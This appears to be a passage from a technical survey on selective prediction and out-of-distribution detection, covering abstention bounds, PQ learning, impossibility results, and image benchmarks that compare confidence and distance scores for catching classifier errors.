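Certainty does cost coverage. For a class of |H| hypotheses and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

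With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the strategy answers at least 93% of inputs and is never wrong. Under the same conditions, a learner that picks any surviving hypothesis and answers everything has an error rate of at most about 0.1%, because its bound contains ln |H| instead of |H|. The bounds differ because each surviving hypothesis may be wrong on a different small set of inputs, and the strategy has to abstain on all of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that their bound is tight up to constant factors. The worst case is a class in which each hypothesis labels exactly one input positive, since every negative example then eliminates only one hypothesis.

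### Linear classifiers and the number of dimensions

Most useful classes are infinite. This isn't a problem for thresholds, which also form an infinite class, but the region of agreement can disappear for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs by a line or a plane.

To test a new input, El-Yaniv and Wiener add it to the training set twice, once with each label. If a plane can separate the two classes in both versions, linear classifiers that fit the data can label the input differently, so the strategy abstains. If only one version is separable, that version's label is correct. Geometrically, the strategy accepts an input as positive if it lies in the convex hull of the positive examples or directly behind that hull as seen from some point in the hull of the negatives. The accepted region can again extend without limit away from the data, while the strategy abstains in the space between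 the classes.

With d coordinates and at most d training examples in general position (with no accidental alignments), a plane that fits the examples can give almost any new input either label, so the examples prove practically nothing about that input. Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 that covers larger training sets. A plane can label 1,000 training inputs in general position in many different ways. For a typical new input, the share of these labellings that leave its label undecided is 0.2% with two coordinates, 1% with ten, 11% with 100, 95% with 500 and 100% with 1,000. These figures give every such labelling equal weight, so a particular problem can be much easier or harder.

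In the worst case, even in two dimensions, the strategy abstains on every new input, however many examples it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this by putting the positive examples on one arc and the negative examples on another, with the arcs bulging towards each other. Any new point on either arc sticks out slightly beyond the hull of the examples on that arc, towards the other arc, so a line can separate it from them.

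A theorem by Steve Hanneke, which *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites, identifies the classes in which this cannot happen. Take a hypothesis in the class and a set of inputs such that, for each input, another hypothesis in the class disagrees with the first on that input and no other input in the set. The star number of the class is the size of the largest such set. If the star number s is finite, a learner that sees T random inputs one at a time, learning each label afterwards, abstains at most about s · ln T times, whatever the distribution. Thresholds have a star number of 2, which gives at most about 28 abstentions in a million inputs. Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, because however many points are placed on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest.

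Assumptions about the inputs can limit how often a linear classifier abstains. If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of abstentions is at most of order (ln m)^(d²)/m for a fixed confidence, where m is the number of training examples and d the number of coordinates. Ignoring constants, this bound falls below 1 at about 5,500 examples for two coordinates, 2.6 × 10^13 for three and 10^281 for ten. The bound is probably loose, but it offers no practical assurance beyond a few dimensions.

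### Assumptions that extend the region

Knowing the law helps even more with numerical predictions. If the output is exactly linear in d inputs, d + 1 noiseless examples in general position determine it everywhere. But the examples must vary in every direction. Suppose the law is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training input has x₁ = x₂. The data then determine w₁ + w₂ but neither weight separately. This is enough to predict the output at (100, 100), even if that is far from every training input, but not at (1, 2).

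Noise in the training data limits how far a developer can extrapolate a fitted line. With 100 inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the line is 0.01 at x = 1.5, about 0.05 at x = 3 and about 0.3 at x = 10. A developer who can tolerate errors of around 1 could therefore use the line well outside the range of the training inputs, provided the true law is linear.

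If the true rule isn't a straight line, these standard errors can be badly misleading. Suppose the true rule is y = x + 0.1(x − 1)(x − 2). Between 1 and 2, it differs from the line y = x by at most 0.025, a quarter of the noise. The 100 examples determine the coefficient 0.1 only to within about 0.13, so a statistical test would usually miss the curve. At x = 10, the fitted line is off by about 7.2, more than 20 times its standard error.

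Additive rules also allow extrapolation to new combinations of familiar values. Suppose the price of a sandwich is the price of the bread plus the price of the filling, and receipts show that rye with cheese costs 7, rye with ham 9 and wheat with ham 8. Wheat with cheese must then cost 8 − 9 + 7 = 6, even though no receipt lists it. With ten breads and ten fillings, 19 well-chosen receipts determine all 100 prices. If an additive rule has 20 inputs with ten possible values each, 181 well-chosen examples can determine its output for all 10^20 combinations.

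Training data that includes every value of each input may still not determine the output for a new combination. Suppose a sandwich's price is the price of its bread plus the price of its filling, and the only receipts are for rye with cheese and wheat with ham. These receipts include every bread and filling, but they don't determine the price of rye with ham, because they don't show how much of each total is for the bread. The price of every combination can be worked out only if any two receipts are linked by a chain of receipts, each sharing a bread or a filling with the next. In 2022, Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma proved a similar result for sums of arbitrary nonlinear functions. These models extrapolate to new combinations if each input separately keeps about the same distribution as in training and the features' covariance is well-conditioned, which roughly means that the inputs are not too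 strongly correlated.

The guarantee fails if there is an interaction. If the café gives a discount on wheat with cheese, the three other receipts still fit the additive rule. The same could happen with two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. Only an example of the missing combination can reveal the interaction, and the assumption was meant to make that example unnecessary.

Under a weaker assumption, the guarantee holds only near the training data. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applies the agreement rule to the last stage of a neural network, which assigns a score to each class. The margin is one class's score minus that of its closest rival. Khosravani assumes that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance in the network's internal representation. If a labelled example has a margin of at least m, then every classifier that meets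 these conditions gives the same label to all inputs within a distance m/L of that example in this representation. For example, if m = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5.

When one value of L applies to all classes, the region of agreement is a union of balls around the labelled examples, as in the support estimate of Devroye and Wise, but the radius comes from an assumption about how fast the labels can change rather than the spacing of the data. Staying near the training inputs makes sense if the developer is willing to assume only local smoothness. Khosravani stresses that the method certifies agreement, which amounts to correctness only if the true labels also come from a classifier of this kind.

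Often no hypothesis in the class fits the world perfectly. El-Yaniv and Wiener extend their approach to this case in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, with a weaker guarantee. Under certain conditions on the problem, the learner can match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers. If the best hypothesis is wrong on some of those inputs, the learner will be wrong there too.

### Using unlabelled inputs from deployment

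Because the agreement rule allows no errors, it abstains on every input for many hypothesis classes. Learners can abstain less often if a small error rate is acceptable and they can use unlabelled deployment inputs to decide where to answer.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples with inputs from the training distribution P, and n unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution Q, which can be anything. It returns a classifier h and a region S in which to use it. The goal, for any P and Q, is

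Pr( rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here rej_P is the share of training-type inputs outside S, and err_Q is the share of deployment inputs that are inside S and that h gets wrong. No learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on deployment inputs, because Q might consist entirely of unpredictable ones. The rejection rate under Q is at most rej_P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

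The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way. It then searches the class for a rival classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment inputs as possible. If these disagreements make up more than a share ε of the deployment sample, Rejectron removes from S, the set of accepted inputs, every input on which the two classifiers differ, and searches again. Otherwise it stops. Each removal takes out more than a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε removals. An ordinary training procedure can find the rival when run on an artificial data set in which the training examples keep their labels and are counted many times, while the accepted deployment inputs get the opposite of h's answers.

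The proof works because the true rule is a possible rival. It agrees with h on all the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted deployment inputs, the search would find a rival that disagrees with h on at least as many of them, and continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it will probably reject few new inputs from P.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where

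ε* = √( 8·D·ln(2n) / n ) + 8·ln(16/δ) / n

D is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is the number of coordinates plus one. With nine coordinates, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bounds are 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. Without a distribution shift, a standard bound on the error rate for the same class is about 0.03%. The gap is partly unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can make the sum of errors and rejections fall faster than √(D/n).

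These requirements grow far more slowly with dimension than those for estimating a level set. With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, about 200 million examples of each kind would guarantee at most 5% rejections and 10% errors. That is a lot of data, but far less than estimating a level set would take. Rejectron needs to find only the places where rival classifiers disagree and deployment inputs occur, and it never estimates the support of P.

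The unlabelled inputs are essential. If S is fixed in advance and contains a single input that h misclassifies, an adversary can send that input repeatedly, and the error rate approaches 100%. Rejectron can detect a cluster of deployment inputs on which a rival classifier's predictions differ from h's.

The guarantee still requires that the true rule belong to the class and stay the same between training and deployment. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the rejections may fall mainly on one group of people, in which case they advise collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a change in the inputs is likely to harm a model's accuracy.

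Finding the best rival can be computationally infeasible even for simple classes. In 2021, Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that PQ learning is equivalent to a form of learning with one-sided noise, which is easier than the general noise-tolerant learning that Rejectron's guarantee relied on. In 2023, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan proposed another way around the difficulty, called testable learning with distribution shift. Their learner accepts or refuses the deployment distribution as a whole. It gives a classifier only if the samples pass a test, and it then guarantees that the classifier has low error on deployment inputs. The test must pass with high probability when the input distribution has not changed, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

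They found efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, intersections of several linear classifiers and decision trees, when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over bit strings. Part of the method is comparing moments, such as averages of products of coordinates, between the two samples. For linear classifiers, they also estimate how many deployment inputs fall where the remaining candidates disagree.

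The early tests could reject an entire deployment because of a tiny shift. In 2024, Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan developed versions that tolerate moderate shifts, and efficient PQ learners for some of the same classes. These results assume mathematically convenient training distributions that photographs and text do not follow.

### Guarantees for every single input

Like selective and conformal prediction, PQ learning controls only an average over inputs. A short argument shows that no method can give a useful guarantee at every input for every distribution.

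Suppose a method gives a range of plausible labels at each input, and the range at every x is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution. If inputs vary continuously, we can choose a neighbourhood around x so small that the training set almost certainly contains nothing from it. We could then change the labels in that neighbourhood to any other values, however extreme, and the method would see the same training data and return the same range. Because the guarantee must also hold for the changed labels, the range has to include arbitrarily extreme labels, and its expected length is infinite. For the same reason, validated regions need a limit on how fast the error can change.

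In 2019, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. They required 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs, without naming the groups in advance. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses then fall in one group that makes up 5% of inputs, they are at most a tenth of that group. They proved that no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better than this. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of inputs would require 99.99% coverage overall, and the ranges would usually be too wide to be useful.

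The practical response is to choose a limited set of groups in advance, such as age bands or camera types, and use labelled data to calibrate the ranges for each group.

### When a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be learned

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that detecting OOD inputs is often impossible too, even though the detector only has to tell where an input came from. If the training distribution and the foreign distribution overlap, every detector must make some errors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines the case where the two supports are disjoint.

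Even if the distributions of familiar and foreign inputs have disjoint supports, a finite training sample isn't enough to guarantee that a learner can tell them apart. The sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of such distributions, and an input that is foreign in one pair is familiar in another. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of deployment inputs is foreign, no learner can guarantee an expected detection error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs. When half the inputs are foreign, this bound is 25%, compared with a 50% error from guessing.

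If the developer knows that every foreign input lies more than a distance τ from the support, the balls of radius τ around the training inputs contain no foreign inputs, and with enough examples their union covers nearly all the familiar ones. If the support also has a known maximum diameter R, the developer can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance, but in the worst case this number grows roughly like (R/τ)^d. Without a limit on the diameter, the learner still succeeds eventually, but the developer can't bound the sample size in advance, which Garov and Chaudhuri call non-uniform learnability. They get similar results without a gap between the support and the foreign inputs if either distribution has a density whose rate of change is suitably limited.

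Knowing that the support is convex helps only in some cases. If it is convex, the convex hull of the training inputs lies inside it and can never contain a foreign input from a disjoint support. On a line, the hull also soon covers almost all familiar inputs, but in two or more dimensions it may not. Suppose 99% of the training distribution lies on a circle and 1% in its interior. The hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so it misses at least 99% of familiar inputs. The linear classifiers on two arcs failed for the same geometric reason. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no other method can succeed on all such distributions.

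If the inputs also have a density, they cannot concentrate on the edge itself, and the hull works given enough examples. But the density can concentrate in a thin ring next to the edge, and a thinner ring requires more examples. No single sample size therefore suffices for all convex supports, even those of bounded diameter.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a short proof that no detector can work against every foreign distribution. Let R be the set of inputs that a detector rejects. If half the inputs are foreign, the error rate is

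½ · ( 1 + P_in(R) − P_out(R) )

where P_in and P_out are the probabilities under the training and foreign distributions. A foreign distribution that avoids R makes this at least ½, no better than tossing a coin. Such a distribution always exists if the detector accepts anything at all, and a detector that rejects everything has an error rate of exactly ½.

Seleznova and colleagues propose redefining out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as recovering the support of the training distribution and counting everything outside it as OOD. They argue that an input's OOD status shouldn't depend on which foreign distribution produced it, because the model's prediction doesn't. This definition gives the detector a well-defined target. They also regard an input as effectively in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly, but that criterion describes the competence region, which need not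 match the support.

It is possible to prove that some inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution. One method represents each input by a vector of features, which in GradPCA are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The training distribution's feature vectors may span only some of the possible directions. If a new input's vector has any component outside that span, and the features vary continuously around that input, then the input is outside the support. An input whose vector lies within the span may still be far from all the training data, so passing the test doesn't prove that it is in the support. If the training features vary in every direction, the test can't reject any input.

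For a linear law, this test also identifies where the training data determine the correct answer. If every training input has x₁ = x₂ and the features are the inputs themselves, the test accepts (100, 100), where the data determine the answer, and rejects (1, 2), where they don't. A deep network's labels need not be linear in its gradients, so passing the test doesn't prove anything about whether the network is right.

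## Image experiments: do distances from the training data predict errors

Worst-case proofs don't show how well a boundary works for a particular network and realistic images. Researchers have tested this repeatedly on standard image collections. In most of these experiments, a classifier's own confidence predicts its errors better than distance from the training data does. Distance helps mainly with images that look nothing like the training set.

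### Scores and how to measure them

A monitor usually gives each image a number, or score, and rejects the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score comes from the classifier's output. The network computes a number z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the network assigns to any class. If the outputs for cat, dog and truck are 3, 1 and 0 before the softmax, the network predicts "cat" with a probability of 84%. The three probabilities add up to 1 even if the image shows something else, such as a teapot.

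The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, which here are the numbers in its last layer before the output. Let e(x) be the feature vector of image x, μ_c the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The score is

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much the training features vary in each direction. A 5-unit offset from a class centre adds 25 to the score if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10. The images with D(x) below a threshold are those whose features lie inside an ellipsoid around one of the class centres. If a class's features are normally distributed, its ellipsoid is a density level set in feature space.

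A third score is the likelihood of an image under a generative model, a network that learns to produce images like those in the training set. Some of these models can also compute a density for any image. Rejecting low-density images applies the plug-in rule with a neural network in place of the kernel estimate.

Most researchers compare scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance. The experimenter sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then measures the share of foreign images it accepts. Both measures can also be used for errors, with misclassified images in place of foreign ones and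 correctly classified images in place of familiar ones.

### What a perfect detector of foreign images would achieve

Guérin and colleagues ran their simulated detector, which knew the source of every image, on 27 foreign data sets. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each collection had three foreign sets with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to cause errors. They used two kinds of network, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

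The classifier is always wrong about an image from a new class, because the right answer is not among its options. With new classes, the detector therefore never rejected a correct answer, but it missed more than 7% of errors in the median experiment.

That percentage depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier that is 93% accurate on familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It makes 700 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the others, so a detector that flags exactly the images from new classes catches 93% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images are from new classes, the classifier makes 693 errors on familiar images and 100 on the others, and the same detector catches only 13% of all errors.

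With altered images and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers. For example, a ResNet was 93.7% accurate on the original CIFAR-10 test images, 80.4% when Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness factor, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. A detector that rejected every image at double brightness would block about four correct answers for each error it prevented. Even at three times, the level in the main experiments, it would block more correct answers than errors. There is also no obvious brightness level at which a photograph should count as outside the training distribution.

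Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, giving those that needed a threshold the best possible one. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the network's features. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features. The other four, which used the network's outputs, were the maximum softmax probability, a related "energy" score, and versions of both that first clip unusually large activations. The monitors' ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box caught clearly the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as clearly at detecting foreign images. A developer who chose a monitor by its results on foreign images could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

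They caught slightly more errors with one easy change, drawing the boxes around only the correctly classified training images. Misclassified training images are often outliers in feature space, so a box that contains them has to be much larger. Excluding them raised the mean share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were really errors stayed at about 68%. The gain was consistent across scenarios, but they tested it only on a simple version of Outside-the-Box. The change also requires training labels to identify which images the model misclassifies.

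### When the features do not separate cats from dogs

Real monitors are much worse than the simulated one at recognising foreign images, and Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They measured detection of foreign data, so their results do not include errors on familiar images.

In one test, a small ResNet learned to classify only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs, so cats and dogs almost entirely overlapped in its feature space. The softmax has the same problem because the network calculates it from the same features.

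To find out how common this overlap is, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for each of four networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the network's features for both familiar and foreign images, labelled by source. Even with this information, which no real monitor has, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the more difficult foreign collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these features, but they tested only linear separation, and a curved boundary might do better.

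The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, largely because it uses every feature, including many that don't help distinguish the two collections. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one foreign collection made detection of others worse, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing which foreign images the model will receive.

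Confidence scores have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and networks are less confident about these even though they are familiar. Confidence scores separated such photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On average across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones. Low confidence on an ambiguous photograph may still be useful in a monitor meant to prevent errors, since the classifier is probably more likely to be wrong there.

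Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on the collection it was trained on. A filter based on its confidence scores accepted more than 95% of examples from another collection, SNLI. This counts as a failure to detect foreign data, but it may not be a failure to predict errors. SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have been right on many of the examples the filter accepted.

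One proposed remedy is outlier exposure. During training, the developer adds unrelated images and rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over all the classes when it sees them. The training loss becomes

L = E_in[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + α · E_out[ ℓ(f(x′), u) ]

where u gives every class the same probability and α sets the weight of the added images. On CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most collections with new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on the original test images, and by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes. The network had learned to be unsure about many images that it would otherwise have classified correctly, so the remedy made its competence region smaller.

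Adding an "anything else" class has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters or mice.

Results improve slowly as networks get larger and their training gets broader. Even with the largest network in the study, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of new classes. The best practical monitor did much worse than the oracle at every network size.

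### Why foreign images can have a high density

Generative models can have similar problems, even though they do not depend on the features that a classifier happens to learn. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

Even a perfect density estimate can give an atypical image a higher density than typical ones. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 pixel values is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The image with the highest density is plain grey, and its density is about 10^667 times that of a typical image from the distribution. A random draw almost never looks plain grey, though, because noisy images fill a vastly larger volume than nearly grey ones. Any region defined by a minimum density must therefore include the grey image if it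 includes the typical ones. House numbers vary less in colour and texture than the photographs in CIFAR-10, which puts them closer to the centre of the distribution.

In 2021, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh pointed out a deeper difficulty, which is that densities depend on the coordinates in which someone records the data. If y is a smooth, reversible function of x, then

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |dy/dx|

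Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 cm, and the side length x has density 2x. The table gives the density for a small cube and a large one when the factory records each cube's side length, face area or volume.

| Recorded quantity | Density for a 0.1 cm cube | Density for a 0.9 cm cube |
|---|---|---|
| Side length, x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Area of a face, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

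A monitor that rejects inputs with low density would reject small cubes in the first case and large ones in the last. But the cubes are the same in every case, and any classifier that can convert between the three measurements makes the same errors on them. A density level set therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The support does not, because any continuous, reversible change of coordinates maps the old support exactly onto the new one.

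Li and colleagues note that the ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density does not depend on the coordinates either. But calculating it requires knowing the foreign density. In their example, familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with exactly the right density for the familiar numbers has an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the centre far below 0 gives larger numbers lower densities and reaches 0.92, the best possible value for these two curves. If the foreign numbers were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still reach 0.86, while the wrong one would fall to 0.08.

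Similarly, when Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of real ImageNet features less accurate, it became better at detecting foreign images. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities. The models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at recognising CIFAR-10 images as foreign.

### Benchmarks that count errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that much of this research claims to prevent a classifier's failures but tests only whether a monitor can identify an image's source. They compared monitors by the classifier's error rate on the images each monitor accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds, so a lower average is better.

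Jaeger and colleagues used ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For the entirely new classes, they left out familiar images that the model misclassified, so those rows measure only how well each score separates correctly classified familiar images from images of new classes.

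| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers with photographs from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

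The softmax did better than the Mahalanobis distance for every change that kept the same set of classes, often by a wide margin. The Mahalanobis distance did better only in some of the tests with new classes. None of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

They also found that many comparisons had put the softmax at a disadvantage by storing its probabilities in 32 bits, which rounds many of them to exactly 1 and makes those impossible to rank. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32 to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

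Later benchmarks mostly agree. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested many scores on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and on vision transformers. They sorted the foreign collections into near, middle and far groups. On both kinds of network, simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting misclassified familiar images. On convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the foreign images grew more distant. On vision transformers, the leading scores for foreign images mostly measured how much of an image's feature vector falls outside the directions in which the training features vary.

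No score was best everywhere, and the results depended on how tightly a network clusters the features of each class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured this clustering to predict which scores would suit a new network, without using any foreign images. They cite one medical imaging benchmark in which no score beat the softmax across all sources of failure and another in which feature-based scores did best. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting failures.

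### Combining confidence and familiarity

A monitor could use both confidence and distance if confidence is better at identifying errors on familiar images and distance is better at identifying very unfamiliar ones. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) combines them into one estimate of the probability that the classifier is right. It starts from the same lower bound as Rajendran and LeVine, which multiplies the probability that an image is familiar by the probability that the model is right on familiar images.

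For familiarity, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. With ℓ(x) as the reconstruction error, the estimate is

ρ(x) = p_max · Σ_c p_c · [ 1 − Φ( (ℓ(x) − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z ) ]

Here p_c is the softmax probability of class c, and p_max is the largest such probability. The reconstruction error has mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c on held-out images of class c, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracketed term is near 1 for a small reconstruction error and near 0 for a large one. Pohland and Tomlin choose z so that the average estimate on held-out familiar images matches the classifier's accuracy.

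They tested the method on images of a lunar landscape, German speed-limit signs and a park. The foreign images showed human habitation on the moon, a speed limit missing from the training set and the area around the park's pavilion. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers on familiar images first from errors on familiar images, then from foreign images.

| Task | Images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | PaRCE |
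|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | Moon | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| | Signs | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| | Park | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Correct or foreign | Moon | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| | Signs | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| | Park | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

PaRCE was excellent at recognising foreign images, but at identifying errors on familiar ones it was worse than the softmax in two of the three cases and no better in the third. In the park, the Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax at identifying errors too. But dividing the network's outputs by a constant before applying the softmax raised the softmax result there from 0.67 to 0.87, perhaps partly by avoiding the rounding problem.

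PaRCE did better when Pohland and Tomlin altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation or noise of familiar images. For road signs, it separated changes that left the classifier's accuracy high from those that made accuracy low with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the softmax. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.31, well below chance, because it tended to rate images as more familiar when the changes reduced accuracy more.

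Adding a distance can also make a monitor worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested how well several scores identified its errors on ordinary test images. The AUROC was 0.92 for the softmax probability and 0.82 for the distance to the centre of the predicted class. Combining both with the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) gave only 0.88.

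Gogulapati then used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that guaranteed an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Entropy alone let the classifier answer 84.8% of test images, while the three-part combination let it answer 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on either the distance or the combination could meet the guarantee. The experiment used only one network, and its distance measure ignores correlations between features, so a better measure might have done less harm.

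Another option is to give each score its own threshold and accept an image only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* on mixtures of familiar and foreign images, counting every accepted foreign image as an error. For a transformer on ImageNet, using the Mahalanobis distance alongside the softmax score reduced the average error rate from 9.8% to 7.7% when the foreign images were very different from the familiar ones. When they were more similar, the rate fell from 24.1% to 22.6%.

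These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test data. A second score cannot make such a result worse, since one can set its threshold to accept everything. In a fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign collection and then switched to handwritten digits. As the second score, they used ReAct, which clips large activations, instead of a distance. The F1 score rose from 0.244 with the softmax alone to 0.260 with both. Choosing both thresholds on the digits would have given 0.319, so choosing them on the right foreign images would have improved F1 more than adding the second score did.

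### The case for distances, and the choice of test images

Distance scores can still be useful for catching inputs very unlike the training data. In the park experiment, the Mahalanobis distance separated images of the pavilion from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for the softmax. A classifier can be highly confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes, and checking the distance as well may stop some of these failures with little extra computation.

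How well distances predict errors also depends on how the network was trained. Seleznova and colleagues compared pairs of networks with similar designs and accuracy. One network in each pair was first trained on a large general dataset, and the other was trained only on the task's own data. Distance scores tended to do best with the broadly trained networks, while scores that measure abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, did better with the others. A small network trained on only three classes, like the one in the dog test, is therefore a particularly hard case for a distance score.

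All of these results depend on which foreign images the experimenters chose. No detector can work against every foreign distribution, so a good average over a chosen list is weak evidence of how a detector will handle a change that is not on it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps to know the change in advance. It tested 24 combinations of data set, network and monitor against each of nine changes, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on familiar images together with examples of the change being tested.

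Performance fell without those examples, and adding examples of the eight other changes did not make up for the loss. Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone when a developer does not know what changes to expect. Many published comparisons use measures that need no threshold, such as the AUROC, or tune the monitor on data similar to the test data. They may therefore overstate how well a monitor would handle changes its developer did not expect.

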